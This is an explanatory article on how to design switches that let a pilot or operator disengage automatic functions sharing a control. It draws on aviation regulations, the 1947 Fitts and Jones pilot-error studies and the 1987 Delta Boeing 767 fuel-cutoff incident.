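# Switching Off Automation in Shared Controls While the Operator Keeps Control

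## How a person and an automatic function share one control

In many machines, a person and an automatic function send commands to the same moving part. A driver and a lane-keeping system both turn a car's steering column, and a pilot and an autopilot both move an aeroplane's tail surfaces. Engineers call the device that produces the movement an actuator, which may be an electric motor, a hydraulic ram or a fuel valve. While the two commands agree, the person doesn't have to think about where each one comes from. When they conflict, because a sensor has failed or the person has misread what the automatic function is doing, the person needs to stop the automatic commands and keep their own. Some machines allow this with one switch. On others, the only switch within reach stops both sets of commands, or the correct switch is next to one that does something worse.

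### Terms

A garage door with an electric opener can illustrate most of the terms used here. It has a wall button and a timer that lowers the door at ten every night. The *control channel* is the path from a command to the actuator that carries it out, including switches, computers and power supply. For the garage door, it consists of the button, the control box, the wiring and the mains supply to the motor. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on approving autopilots for large aeroplanes, defines an autopilot about as broadly, including sensors, computers, power supplies, servo-motors and wiring. Any part that stays connected to the primary flight controls when the autopilot is off counts as part of those controls instead.

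If the owner presses the wall button while the timer is lowering the door, the door goes back up and the timer stays set for the next night. This is an *override*, in which the person's command temporarily takes priority but the automatic function stays on. Turning the timer off is a *disengagement*, after which it issues no commands until someone engages it again. The switch that turns it off is a *selective cutout*, because the wall button still works. Pulling the motor's plug is a *common cutout*, which stops the actuator for both the timer and the person. The owner then has only the *fallback control*, a cord that frees the door from the motor so that a person can lift it by hand, more slowly and with more effort. An *authority limit* restricts how far or how fast the automatic function may move the actuator. For example, a stop might let the timer lower the door only to knee height,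 while the button could close it fully.

The distinction between sharing and trading control goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). In *shared control*, the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time. In *traded control*, they work on it at different times, and one hands it over to the other. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that a car can have both at once. A driver whose lane-keeping system pushes on the steering wheel shares control of the steering. If the same driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, the driver trades control of the speed.

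In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) found little consensus on how to define shared control. De Winter and his co-authors favour a narrow definition that excludes warning systems, because they only advise, and stability systems that do what no human could do alone. This definition leaves out too much for a discussion of switching automation off, because a stability function that moves a control surface the pilot is also moving raises the same problem whether or not it counts as shared control.

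A *mode* is a configuration of the system with its own behaviour. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives a phone's airplane mode as an example. *Mode confusion* means acting on a wrong belief about which mode the system is in, as when someone types a password with caps lock on. In the FAA guidance, a function is selected when the crew requests it and engaged once the system has met the request. A switch shows only the request, so the US rule for large aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, does not accept the position of a selector switch as an indication of the current mode.

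### The tail of an aeroplane

Several of the best-documented conflicts between pilots and automatic functions involved the controls in the tail. The *elevator* is a hinged flap along the rear edge of the horizontal tail. When the pilot pulls the control column back, the elevator tilts up, the air pushes the tail down and the nose rises. The larger surface in front of the elevator is the horizontal *stabiliser*. On most airliners, a motor slowly changes its angle by turning a long screw. Pilots use the elevator for quick corrections and the stabiliser for *trim*, setting the tail so that the aeroplane holds its attitude with no force on the column. The *autopilot* uses its own motors to control the aeroplane in pitch and roll, and typically in yaw, and it usually commands the trim as well. An *angle-of-attack sensor*, often a small vane on the side of the nose, measures the angle at which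 the air meets the aeroplane. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, so some automatic functions push the nose down when the sensor reads high.

A stabiliser can be so far out of trim that the elevator cannot counteract it. Let s be the angle of the stabiliser away from its trimmed position and d the angle of the elevator. Their combined pitching effect is roughly proportional to s + k·d, where one degree of elevator has the same effect as k degrees of stabiliser. Because the elevator is only the rear part of the tail, k is less than 1. To cancel a mistrim, the pilot needs d = −s/k. Suppose, for illustration, that k = 0.5 and the elevator can travel 15 degrees. A stabiliser 5 degrees out of trim then takes 10 degrees of elevator to hold, which leaves 5 for all other pitch control. If the stabiliser is more than 7.5 degrees out of trim, even full elevator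 cannot cancel the effect.

The pilot may run out of strength sooner than that. The air load on a deflected elevator grows with the square of the airspeed, and on many aircraft types the force at the column grows with it. A mistrim that a pilot can hold with one arm at low speed may therefore need two people at high speed.

### Three switches

A small model separates the good off switches from the bad ones. Write H for the person's command, A for the automatic command, and let e, h and a be switches worth 0 or 1:

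actuator command = e(h·H + a·A)

Switch e controls power to the actuator, switch h connects the person, and switch a connects the automatic function. Suppose the actuator is a trim motor, the pilot commands +1 unit per second (nose up), and a faulty automatic function commands −1.5 units per second (nose down).

| e | h | a | Actuator command | Result in the example | What the person has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
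| 1 | 1 | 1 | H + A | −0.5 | Shared control, and the nose still goes down |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | H | +1 | Normal control (selective cutout) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A | −1.5 | Nothing until the handover (the automatic turn in traded control) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A powered motor that nobody commands |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | The fallback only (common cutout) |

Setting a to 0 leaves the person in control. Setting e to 0 stops both the person and the automatic function, regardless of the other two switches, and the pilot then uses a handwheel or whatever else the designer provided. The switches that Boeing 737 MAX crews had in 2018 and 2019 were of this second kind.

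A trim motor holds its last position when its command is zero, so if the faulty function ran alone for ten seconds before anyone reacted, the stabiliser stays 15 units out. With a = 0, the pilot can run it back electrically in 15 seconds. With e = 0 and a handwheel that moves the stabiliser at a tenth of that speed, the same correction takes two and a half minutes. The later the crew uses a common cutout, the longer the correction by handwheel takes.

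The model is crude because real systems often use weights instead of switches, and many let one command replace the other instead of adding the two. The model also gives H its own path, which real systems do not always do. In control wheel steering, a function on some airliners, the pilot moves the wheel, the autopilot's computer reads the movement, and the autopilot's motors position the control surfaces. The pilot's command therefore passes through the automatic channel, and a fault there can corrupt both the pilot's command and the automatic one.

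### Five ways to stop an automatic function

A person can withdraw the automatic function's command, cut the actuator, rely on a rule that gives their command priority, overpower the function by force, or remove its sensor inputs.

On an airliner, the pilot withdraws the command, setting a to 0, by pressing a button. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on both control wheels, and requires manufacturers to assess what happens if the autopilot stays engaged when the pilot tries to disengage it. Under the FAA guidance, the pilot should be able to find the button without looking and press it without shifting grip or nudging the wheel. Neighbouring switches, such as those for radio or trim, should not get in the way. The guidance also records that crews have mixed up the speed and heading knobs. Pilots who changed aircraft type have also confused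 the button that disengages the automatic thrust with the one that commands a go-around, an abandoned landing. These are *substitution errors*, in which a person operates one control while intending to operate another, and they are as possible with an off switch as with any other control.

The effect of cutting power to an actuator depends on whether the person's commands also go through it. Dynon (2014), a maker of avionics for light aircraft, describes autopilot motors that the pilot can stop by cutting their power with a dedicated switch or by pulling a circuit breaker. This is a selective cutout because the motors serve only the autopilot and the pilot's stick has its own linkage. Where the person's commands go through the same motor, cutting its power is a common cutout, which disables both. For large aeroplanes, the FAA does not accept circuit breakers as an alternative means of disengagement.

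A priority rule sets a to 0 whenever the person gives a command. For example, some autopilots disengage when the pilot operates the trim switch, which returns control to the pilot. The FAA guidance allows this if the aeroplane does not lurch, but it also allows the opposite design, in which the system blocks trim changes while the autopilot is on and pressing the switch has no effect.

A pilot can override an autopilot by force without using a switch, which is especially useful when another aircraft appears in the windscreen. Dynon gives this situation as a reason for building motors that a pilot can overpower by hand without damage. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 23.1329 Automatic pilot system* (2010), which then applied to small aeroplanes, let designers choose between an autopilot that the pilots could quickly disengage and one that a single pilot could overpower. The Code of Federal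 Regulations' *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024) still requires that a single pilot be able to overpower the autopilot in large helicopters.

On large aeroplanes, the FAA wants the autopilot to disengage completely when the pilot applies a significant force to the controls. It mentions 25 pounds (about 110 newtons) as the level found significant on some types, with higher thresholds acceptable during some approaches and landings, where nuisance disengagements matter more. Forces just below the threshold are a problem because the autopilot stays on, and the pilot may hold the elevator while the automatic trim moves the stabiliser the other way. The pilot seems to be overpowering the autopilot until the elevator reaches the end of its travel. The FAA advises that the trim should not run against the pilot in this way.

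Removing the sensor inputs is the least direct method. The switch a stays at 1, and the person tries to make A itself go to zero. Whether that works depends on what the programmers specified for missing data. If someone tapes over a night lamp's light sensor to turn the lamp off, the lamp comes on instead. A sensor may also feed displays and other functions that the person wants to keep.

A function can also disengage itself after it detects a fault. The FAA calls a system fail-passive if a failure causes no significant deviation in flight path or attitude and leaves no trim problem that the pilot cannot easily handle. Less careful designs may hand over control at a bad moment. For example, an autopilot may compensate for ice on one wing or a fuel imbalance by holding the controls near their limit without alerting the pilot, and then disengage. The FAA guidance notes that such cases have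 progressed to loss of control, and recommends an alert before the autopilot disengages ("bark before bite"). Self-disengagement is also limited because, as Jalaeian and colleagues say of automation in general, a machine cannot reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong. A monitor that relies on a broken sensor will not disconnect the function, so the operator needs a manual off switch for faults that the monitor misses.

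### What shared-control systems look like elsewhere

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) surveys 55 shared-control systems from digital games, driving, creative tools, mobility aids, remotely operated robots and surgery, and classifies them along four dimensions. *AI Role* describes who does which task and when. *Supervision* describes whether either party corrects the other, and *Influence* describes whether either adjusts its actions to the other's. *Mediation*, the dimension closest to the switch model, describes whether the system combines the two commands or selects one of them. The survey lists 42 systems that combine commands and 13 that select one. One of the powered wheelchairs averages the user's command and the planner's, which is equivalent to setting both h and a to one half.

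In their classification, the automatic function alone supervises the person in 23 of the 55 systems, and the person alone supervises the function in only 9. Six have supervision in both directions and 17 have none. One lane-keeping assistant ignores the driver's steering when it might take the car out of its lane, so in the model's terms the machine operates the switch h. Letting the machine override the person may be right for a wheelchair user who cannot steer around obstacles unaided, but it makes an off control more important. None of the four dimensions covers how an off control is wired, meaning which parts of the channel the two commands share and what the person has left when the assistance stops.

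### Fixed control laws and learned functions

Most of the automatic functions in the aircraft, ship and car cases that follow are fixed control laws. An engineer wrote down how the output depends on the inputs, for instance "if the angle of attack exceeds this value, move the stabiliser nose-down for a set number of seconds". A learned function gets that dependence from training on data, and it may be impossible to write out. The Cimolino and Graham survey classifies both kinds on the same axes and calls them all AI, from a wheelchair that learns its user's intentions to a racing game that holds the accelerator down.

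The difference matters little for an off switch, because the switches e, h and a act on the command A however the function produced it. A selective cutout that works on a fixed law will also work on a neural network in the same position, and a common cutout will still disconnect the person along with the function. Jalaeian and colleagues reason similarly. Their heuristics, written for both AI and older automation, include the rule that users must be able to take full control. They illustrate the danger of breaking this rule with the 737 MAX, whose function was a fixed law. They add that the heuristics still need empirical testing.

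Faults in learned functions are harder to foresee, which weakens any monitor that has to recognise a fault before it disconnects the function. Some learned functions also use the person's command as an input instead of passing it on. In the wheelchair that learns its user's intentions, the planner uses the joystick signal to work out what the user probably meant, then sends its own command to the motors. Switching off the planner leaves the user stationary unless the builder has also connected the joystick directly to the motors.

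## What the 1947 pilot-error study found about confusable controls

An off switch helps only if the operator reaches for the right control. The best-known study of pilots operating the wrong one is *Analysis of Factors Contributing to 460 "Pilot-Error" Experiences in Operating Aircraft Controls*, a 1947 report by the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones. They worked at Wright Field in Ohio, home of the US Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory. One of the errors they catalogued had already wrecked aircraft during the Second World War.

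### Chapanis and the landing gear

Flaps are panels that crews extend from the back of the wing to fly slowly and retract after landing. Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997) recounts that in 1943 Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, had to find out why crews of P-47 fighters and of B-17 and B-25 bombers so often retracted the wheels instead. He saw that the flap and wheel controls were side by side, and most were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and by Roscoe's account its crews never made the error.

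As a quick repair, the Army put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the landing-gear control and a wedge on the end of the flap control. This is *shape coding*, giving each control a shape that a person can identify by feel. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, makes the slightly more cautious claim that the confusion was virtually eliminated. Neither gives accident counts from before and after the change, and Roscoe's history rests largely on his own recollections and correspondence. The C-47's controls differed from the bombers' in both position and manner of operation, so comparing the aircraft can't show which difference protected the C-47's crews, and Chapanis's repair changed neither.

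### The 460 accounts

Fitts and Jones collected their 460 errors through interviews and written reports, as Walsh describes. They started from the proposition that many accidents result from the design of equipment and its position in the cockpit. Their companion report on 270 instrument-reading errors, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), gives more detail about the method. Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe an error they had made or had seen someone else make. They accepted only detailed, first-hand accounts and kept every report anonymous. Most of the contributors were serving military pilots, and some were former pilots then at civilian universities.

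An undated post-war newspaper article, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, gives rounded shares for the control errors. It attributes these figures to an air force study of flyers' experiences and does not name Fitts and Jones, but the categories match theirs.

| Kind of error | What the pilot did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Operated the wrong control | Half |
| Adjustment | Moved a control too far, too little or too slowly | Nearly a fifth |
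| Forgetting | Left out an action | Nearly a fifth |
| Reversal | Moved a control the wrong way | Part of the remainder |
| Unintentional operation | Moved a control without meaning to | Part of the remainder |
| Inability to reach | Could not get to a control when it was needed | Part of the remainder |

About a fifth of all the errors involved the levers that control engine power, including those for fuel mixture, propeller pitch and the supercharger. Pilots had to move these levers in a fixed order to increase power and in the reverse order to reduce it, but few aeroplanes had them arranged in the order of use. Confusion between the flap and wheel controls came second, accounting for one in eight of all errors and a quarter of the substitutions.

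Substitution accounted for only 13 per cent of the 270 instrument-reading errors. One likely reason is that pilots have to look at a dial to read it but may reach for a lever while looking at the runway.

These shares are not error rates. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, calls the method a critical-incident technique and groups it with surveys that identify and define problems, as distinct from controlled experiments. The number of reports about a given control depends on three things:

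reports ∝ u · p · r

Here u is how often pilots use the control, p is the chance of an error on each use, and r is the chance that the person who made or saw the error survives, remembers it and reports it. Fitts and Jones had no count of correct uses, so they could not separate p from u and r. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot moves the power levers 40 times in a flight and the flap and wheel levers 4 times, and that r is the same for both groups. The power levers then account for 20 per cent of reports from 40 uses, and the flap and wheel levers for 12.5 per cent from 4. The flap and wheel levers would be about six times as error-prone per use as the power levers, although they come second in the survey. Recall probably biases the survey further, since a pilot is more likely to remember collapsing an aircraft onto a runway than briefly moving the wrong mixture lever.

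The 1947 study's error categories have stayed useful longer than its percentages could. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the original questions to flying, driving and using computers. The categories for control errors carried over to the new settings better than those for instrument-reading errors, and drivers and computer users made very similar control errors.

### Telling knobs apart by touch

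*Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) contains two sets of experiments in which, unlike in the survey, the number of attempts was known and the conditions were controlled. Joseph Weitz ran the first set at the Army's School of Aviation Medicine. A person sat at a mock-up with several control handles and watched a red and a green light, whose relative position showed which handle to pull. A correct pull brought up the next pair of lights, while a wrong one turned the lights off for two seconds, during which no response counted.

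Weitz first let people learn one arrangement of four handles and then changed it. When only the positions changed and each signal kept its handle shape, people did slightly worse than a group whose arrangement stayed the same, but the gap was 1.5 times its standard error, which chance could explain. When shape and position changed together, the gap was 3.2 times its standard error. Changing the shapes alone made little difference.

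In his second experiment, Weitz moved the controls for two groups, one with handles that differed in shape and colour and one with identical handles. After the move, the first group averaged about 10 errors and the second 33. The third experiment hid the controls behind a screen. Moving them hurt performance even when the handles had different shapes, though people using them still did better than those with identical handles. When the controls stayed in place, people averaged about 23 errors with differently shaped handles and 31 with identical ones.

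William Jenkins ran the other set of tests, to find out which shapes people confuse. He mounted 25 plastic knobs on a turntable and tested 40 Army pilots, then tested another 40 on a set of 22 knobs. Each blindfolded pilot felt one knob for a second. Jenkins then turned the table, and the pilot felt his way from knob to knob until he thought he had found the same one. With bare hands, the pilots chose wrongly 12 per cent of the time with the first set of knobs and 17 per cent with the second. With flying gloves, the figures rose to 19 and 22 per cent. Jenkins also counted hesitations, where a pilot spent more than a second on a wrong knob before moving on, because such a pause could matter in a cockpit.

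The pilots mostly confused knobs of the same family, such as cubes with wedges, and seldom confused knobs from different families. Jenkins used the error patterns to pick out groups of eight knobs that pilots rarely mixed up. The best group from the second set produced no confusions. He then retested the best eight from the first set together with three knobs from a Navy design, and 30 pilots made 9 errors in 1,080 comparisons. The retest is the stronger evidence, because when the best eight are chosen from a larger set, their low error count is partly due to chance.

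### Why practice leaves slips behind

Psychologists now distinguish *slips* from *mistakes*. In a slip, the person intends the right action but does a different one, as when a pilot means to raise the flaps and raises the wheels instead. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong, as when a pilot misreads the instruments and shuts down a healthy engine. Most substitution errors are slips. Instruction can correct the mistakes of a pilot who doesn't know where the flap lever is or believes it does something else, but it helps much less when the pilot already knows which lever is which.

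Practice may even help cause slips. People pay little attention to a practised movement, so they are less likely to notice when their hand has gone to the neighbouring lever. The old habit also persists if the layout changes. Weitz's subjects made more errors after a change because they had learned the first arrangement.

The data on experience fit this account. Walsh quotes Fitts and Jones's conclusion that practically all Army pilots sometimes made errors with cockpit controls, "regardless of experience or skill". In Jenkins's first test, pilots with more than 1,100 flying hours made slightly more errors than those with fewer than 900, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, he tested their sense of touch at a table, and even the less experienced group had qualified as pilots, so his results cannot show that training has no effect. Weitz's subjects all improved with practice.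 Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator quoted in the *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes* article, wanted both standard cockpits and more training. Training reduces errors while people are learning a layout, but some errors remain that only a change to the equipment is likely to remove.

A slip can also lead to a mistake. General Aviation News (2011) describes a pilot who moved what he took to be the power lever and found that the engine responded only at the two ends of the lever's travel. He turned back for an emergency landing, came down short of the runway and flipped the aeroplane onto its back. Investigators could reproduce the same engine response by moving the propeller condition lever. The pilot had probably been moving that lever, and he seems to have concluded from the response that the engine was failing.

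### Remedies and what they cost

Separating the controls is the simplest remedy, because a hand aiming for one is unlikely to land on another a foot away. But space within reach is limited, so giving one control more room pushes others closer together or further from the operator. In a chapter of the 1947 volume, Fitts wrote that a control must be within 30 inches of the midpoint of the shoulders for more than 95 per cent of aircrew to reach it easily.

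Shape coding takes up almost no space and works in the dark. It is easy to use for two levers but much harder for a whole cockpit, because people can tell only a small number of shapes apart. Jenkins's best groups had eight shapes, while a large cockpit has hundreds of switches. Gloves make shapes harder to identify, and a shape helps only if the person pauses long enough to feel it.

Designers can also make two controls move differently, such as by having one slide and the other turn. An operator who starts the wrong movement then feels resistance. However, one of the movements may no longer match its effect, as moving a control up to raise something does, and a poor match makes reversal errors more likely. Differences in stiffness alone are a weak cue for light controls. When blindfolded pilots in a study in the same volume tried to reproduce a set force on a control wheel, their attempts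 varied by about 23 per cent at 1 pound, compared with roughly 6 per cent above 10 pounds.

A lock prevents a control from moving under set conditions. For example, a lock on the landing-gear lever can hold it in place while the aircraft's weight is on its wheels, which would have stopped the wartime crews from retracting the wheels on the runway. The lock needs a sensor to detect the weight, and if that sensor fails in flight, the crew cannot raise the wheels unless they can override the lock. A lock on an off switch is even riskier, because the fault that makes the switch necessary may also keep it locked.

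A standard layout lets pilots carry habits from one aircraft to the next. Weitz's results directly support this approach, since people relied most on position as a cue. Adopting a standard requires manufacturers to redesign existing cockpits, and during the changeover pilots experience the same interference as with any other change. A standard can also preserve a poor arrangement for decades, because any improvement would cause interference again.

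Guards are covers or raised edges that keep a hand, sleeve or clipboard from moving a switch by accident. They do less to prevent substitution errors, because a person who has chosen the wrong covered switch will lift its cover, although the extra movement gives them another moment to notice the mistake. The main drawback of guards is that they make switches slower to operate.

How much that time matters depends on what the switch disconnects. In the hypothetical tail described earlier, full elevator travel of 15 degrees can just cancel a stabiliser 7.5 degrees out of trim. A faulty automatic function might drive that stabiliser out of trim at half a degree per second. A crew that took 11 seconds to recognise the fault and press an uncovered switch would stop the stabiliser at 5.5 degrees and need 11 degrees of elevator to cancel it. If a cover added three seconds, the stabiliser would reach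 7 degrees, and the crew would have one degree of elevator left.

Suppose also that, in a million flights, crews would accidentally operate the open switch 500 times and the covered one 10 times, and that the fault occurs once. The cover prevents 490 accidental operations and delays one urgent shutdown. With a selective cutout, each accidental operation triggers an alert and the pilot must press a button to re-engage the function, so the designer should probably leave the switch open. With a common cutout, each accidental operation also disables the pilot's powered trim, so the case for a cover is much stronger. But delay also does more harm with a common cutout, because a handwheel that works at a tenth of the motor's speed, as in the earlier example, takes another 30 seconds to undo the extra 1.5 degrees. A selective cutout avoids most of this dilemma.

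### Present US rules

Several of these remedies are now law for large aeroplanes in the United States. Section 25.777 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires designers to place each cockpit control to prevent confusion and accidental operation. The landing-gear control must be forward of the throttles, and the flap control must be behind them and at least 10 inches behind the landing-gear control. Section 25.781 prescribes the general shapes of the knobs, which still include a wheel for the landing gear and a wedge for the flaps.

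Section 25.1302 covers errors more broadly. Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, allow the crew to intervene, and, as far as practicable, help them manage errors reasonably expected in service. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-175, *Controls for Flight Deck Systems* (2011), lists protections against inadvertent operation, including location, physical guards, resistance to movement, tactile cues and interlocks.

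The 10-inch rule and the knob shapes apply to only a few named controls. Most others, including most switches for automatic functions, are covered only by the general requirements. The Flight Safety Foundation has noted that switch-selection errors persisted from the 1940s into the era of electronic displays, which added confusion between automatic modes. The destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew lost track in 2017 of which station was steering, had touchscreen controls. Touchscreens offer no shapes to feel, so operators have to rely more on position to tell controls apart. *The research of touch screen usability in civil aircraft cockpit* reports an experiment in which layout and position significantly affected the error rate but size did not. Error rates ranged from 0.8 per cent at the best of three positions to 2.8 per cent at the worst.

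### Requirements for an off switch

Flaps and wheels were easy to confuse partly because crews used both around landing. The most dangerous controls to place near an off switch are therefore those a crew might need in the same emergency, especially any that cut fuel or power. In 1987 the pilot of a Boeing 767 reached for an engine-computer button and cut off the fuel instead. Designers should prioritise distance over shape, since Weitz found position to be the stronger cue, and put the switch in the same place on every aircraft type a pilot is likely to fly. They should also give it a distinctly different kind of shape from nearby controls and test it on people wearing gloves and looking elsewhere.

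The switch should also have no function except turning the automation off. On some Gulfstream business jets, the switches ahead of the thrust levers only disengage the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, while those behind the levers both engage and disengage it. Many pilots use the rear switches for both, but Code7700's *The Human Engine Interface* (2020) recommends disengaging only with the forward switches, because double-clicking a rear switch can turn the autothrottle back on. A frightened person is likely to press twice, which does no harm if the switch can only turn the automation off.

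Finally, the crew needs a direct sign that the function is off. A crew that presses the wrong switch and has only the aeroplane's behaviour to judge by may conclude that the off switch has failed, much as the pilot who used the wrong lever concluded that his engine had failed.

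## Boeing 767, 1987: reaching for the engine computer button and cutting the fuel

On the early Boeing 767, a pilot could switch off the engine computer and keep setting the power by hand. On 30 June 1987, a Delta Air Lines captain climbing away from Los Angeles tried to switch off the computer but operated the two fuel cutoffs instead, stopping both engines over the Pacific.

### How the pilot and the computer set the fuel flow

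A 767 pilot sets engine power with two thrust levers, one per engine. On the early 767s, each lever positioned a mechanical control that metered fuel to its engine. An *electronic engine control* (EEC) then corrected the flow so the engine delivered the intended thrust without exceeding its limits. In *What happened to this Delta flight?* (xjtguy and Timbo, 2013), a thread on an airline pilots' forum, a pilot who posts as Timbo describes the EEC as a device to prevent over-boosting and over-speeding.

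The switch model applies here with the fuel supply as the actuator:

fuel flow = e(m + a·t)

Here m is the flow the mechanical control sets for the current lever position, t is the EEC's correction, a is the EEC switch and e is the fuel control switch, which turns the engine's fuel on or off. Suppose the engine's limit is 100 units of fuel and the lever is set where the mechanical control would supply 105. The EEC takes off 5 units and the engine runs at its limit. If the pilot switches the EEC off without moving the lever, the flow rises to 105. The pilot therefore first pulls the lever back to where the mechanical control supplies perhaps 90, then presses the switch. The lever still controls the power after that, but the pilot has to watch the engine's temperature and speed because the EEC no longer limits them.

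Setting e to 0 stops the fuel at any lever position. Crews need this control to shut engines down at the gate or in a fire. In flight, cutting the fuel is more serious than cutting power to a trim motor, because the pilot has no handwheel to use instead and can only restart the engine.

| | EEC switch | Fuel control switch |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Square button | Round knob |
| Movement | Push | Lift, then move to cutoff |
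| Position | Behind the thrust levers, about two inches below the fuel switches | Behind the thrust levers |
| What it stops | The computer's correction | All fuel to that engine |
| What the pilot has left | The thrust lever, without automatic limits | A restart |

Much of this detail comes from *mid-1980's dual "flame-outs"*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe that cites the magazine *Aviation Week* and records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The post also describes, from memory, a test flight on which the engines did not respond to the thrust levers just before take-off. The usual remedy was to switch the EECs off and on again. If that memory is accurate, a faulty EEC could do more than get a small correction wrong, and pilots had good reason to want its switch within easy reach.

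### The Delta flight

Soon after Delta Flight 810 took off for Cincinnati, an amber caution light came on. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Can't Explain How Delta Pilot Made Error* reports that the electronic engine control had a fault. A Boeing spokeswoman told the newspaper that the fault was not critical and that the captain needed only to pull back the throttle and push the square button. The captain later told investigators that he had inadvertently pulled the two fuel knobs instead.

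The cabin lights went out and the aeroplane became very quiet. Flight attendants told passengers to put on life jackets. According to an NTSB spokesman, it took about a minute to restore power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Revokes Flight Permit of Delta Pilot*, the captain restarted the engines, but Timbo, who later flew with some of the cabin crew, credits the first officer with quickly moving both switches back. The flight continued to Cincinnati, and no one was seriously hurt.

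The published accounts agree that 194 passengers and eight crew were aboard, but they give different heights. According to the first Los Angeles Times report, the aeroplane fell from 1,600 feet to about 600. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 767-232 N103DA, Tuesday 30 June 1987* (2012) puts the shutdown at about 2,200 feet and the restart at 600. According to the PPRuNe post, the engines stopped as the aeroplane was climbing past 2,000 feet, and it recovered at 500. The newspaper's later article also gives 500 feet as the lowest height.

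These differences affect how narrow the escape was. If the descent had continued at the same average rate, a fall from 1,600 to 600 feet in a minute would have left another 36 seconds, and a fall from 2,200 to 500 feet in a minute would have left about 18. Both estimates may be too high, because an aeroplane that loses power in a climb can slow its descent at first by giving up speed.

### How the hand could go to the wrong switch

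The Boeing spokeswoman pointed out that one control was square and the others round. "How could he make such a mistake? That's a good question," she said. Neither Delta nor the federal investigators had an explanation that week.

Timbo attributes the error to habit, which is plausible given the order of the movements. At the end of every flight, a pilot pulls both thrust levers back to idle, reaches behind them and moves both fuel switches to cutoff. The procedure for an EEC fault also began with pulling the levers back and reaching behind them. Psychologists call it a *capture error* when a familiar routine takes over from a rarer one that starts the same way. A pilot who flies 300 times a year performs the shutdown routine every time, but might switch off an EEC only a few times.

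A capture error would also explain why the different shapes and the locks on the fuel switches did not help. The round knobs would have felt wrong to a pilot checking for a square button, but normal to one carrying out the shutdown routine. The locks required the pilot to lift each switch before moving it. Like switch guards, they mainly prevent accidental movement, and lifting the switches is part of the practised shutdown routine.

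### An earlier shutdown and two changes to the switches

Aviation Safety Network describes the Delta incident as reportedly the second of its kind. The first was probably on a United Airlines flight from San Francisco to Denver on 31 March 1986. Both engines stopped as the 767 climbed through 3,000 feet, and the crew restarted them and returned to San Francisco. The airline initially said that one engine had failed, and the Los Angeles Times repeated this in *767 Jetliner Loses Power in 1 Engine, Returns to S.F* (1986).

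Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 767-222 N609UA, Monday 31 March 1986* (2012) reports the NTSB's finding that the captain had inadvertently shut off the fuel. The board listed low blood sugar and diet as contributing factors. Neither the cause nor the contributing factors mention the EEC switches, and only the two forum accounts connect this flight with the Delta one. Low blood sugar might make a slip more likely, but it does not explain why the slip cut off the fuel to both engines.

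After the Delta incident, the FAA issued an emergency order for a safety guard. Airlines had ten days to fit it to all 77 Boeing 767s in use in the United States and to 30 Boeing 757s, according to the Los Angeles Times, which cited a New York Times report. The *mid-1980's dual "flame-outs"* post describes the guard as a piece of clear acrylic placed between the two fuel control switches to stop a pilot from moving both at once.

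A guard in that position makes it less dangerous for a pilot to confuse a fuel switch with an EEC switch, because the pilot shuts down one engine first and has a chance to notice before touching the other. Suppose a pilot reaching for the EEC switches goes to the fuel switches once in 1,000 attempts, and nine pilots in ten notice when the first engine stops. The chance of losing both engines then falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of losing at least one stays at 1 in 1,000, because the guard does not prevent the confusion.

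According to both forum accounts, the EEC switches were later moved to the overhead panel. Moving them addresses the confusion itself, because a pilot reaching up cannot hit a switch behind the thrust levers by mistake. Reaching for them also no longer resembles the shutdown routine. Starting with the guard made sense because airlines could fit it within days, whereas moving the switches meant changing the cockpit panels and wiring.

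### The pilot or the layout

The FAA also revoked the captain's certificate, effective immediately even if he appealed. It told him that his errors "demonstrated that you do not possess the qualifications necessary" to fly a commercial airliner. The first officer returned to flying after a brief preliminary inquiry.

There is a serious case against the captain. The caution did not require quick action, the controls differed in shape and movement, and Aviation Safety Network records that he failed to coordinate with his first officer. He also moved two switches together, although Delta's training required pilots to operate the EEC switches one at a time, according to the *mid-1980's dual "flame-outs"* post. Had he done so, he would probably have stopped only one engine. But according to the same post, the flight manual told pilots to pull back both thrust levers and then turn both EECs off.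 Timbo remembers a written procedure that dealt only with the affected engine, and a common shortcut of switching off both. Either way, pilots could easily get into the habit of treating the switches as a pair.

The earlier United flight is the first piece of evidence against the layout. If both incidents involved the same confusion, captains at two airlines made the same error within 15 months. The two Delta pilots had 43 years of commercial flying between them, and Fitts and Jones had found 40 years earlier that substitution errors are common among experienced pilots. Revoking one pilot's certificate does not stop the next pilot from reaching behind the levers and making the same mistake. The FAA implicitly accepted that the cockpit needed changing when it ordered the guard.

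Two incidents are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody published how often crews switched off the EEC without trouble. Two errors in 200 attempts would be a rate of 1 in 100, while two in 20,000 would be 1 in 10,000. Even 1 in 10,000 would be high for an error that can stop both engines of an airliner near the ground.

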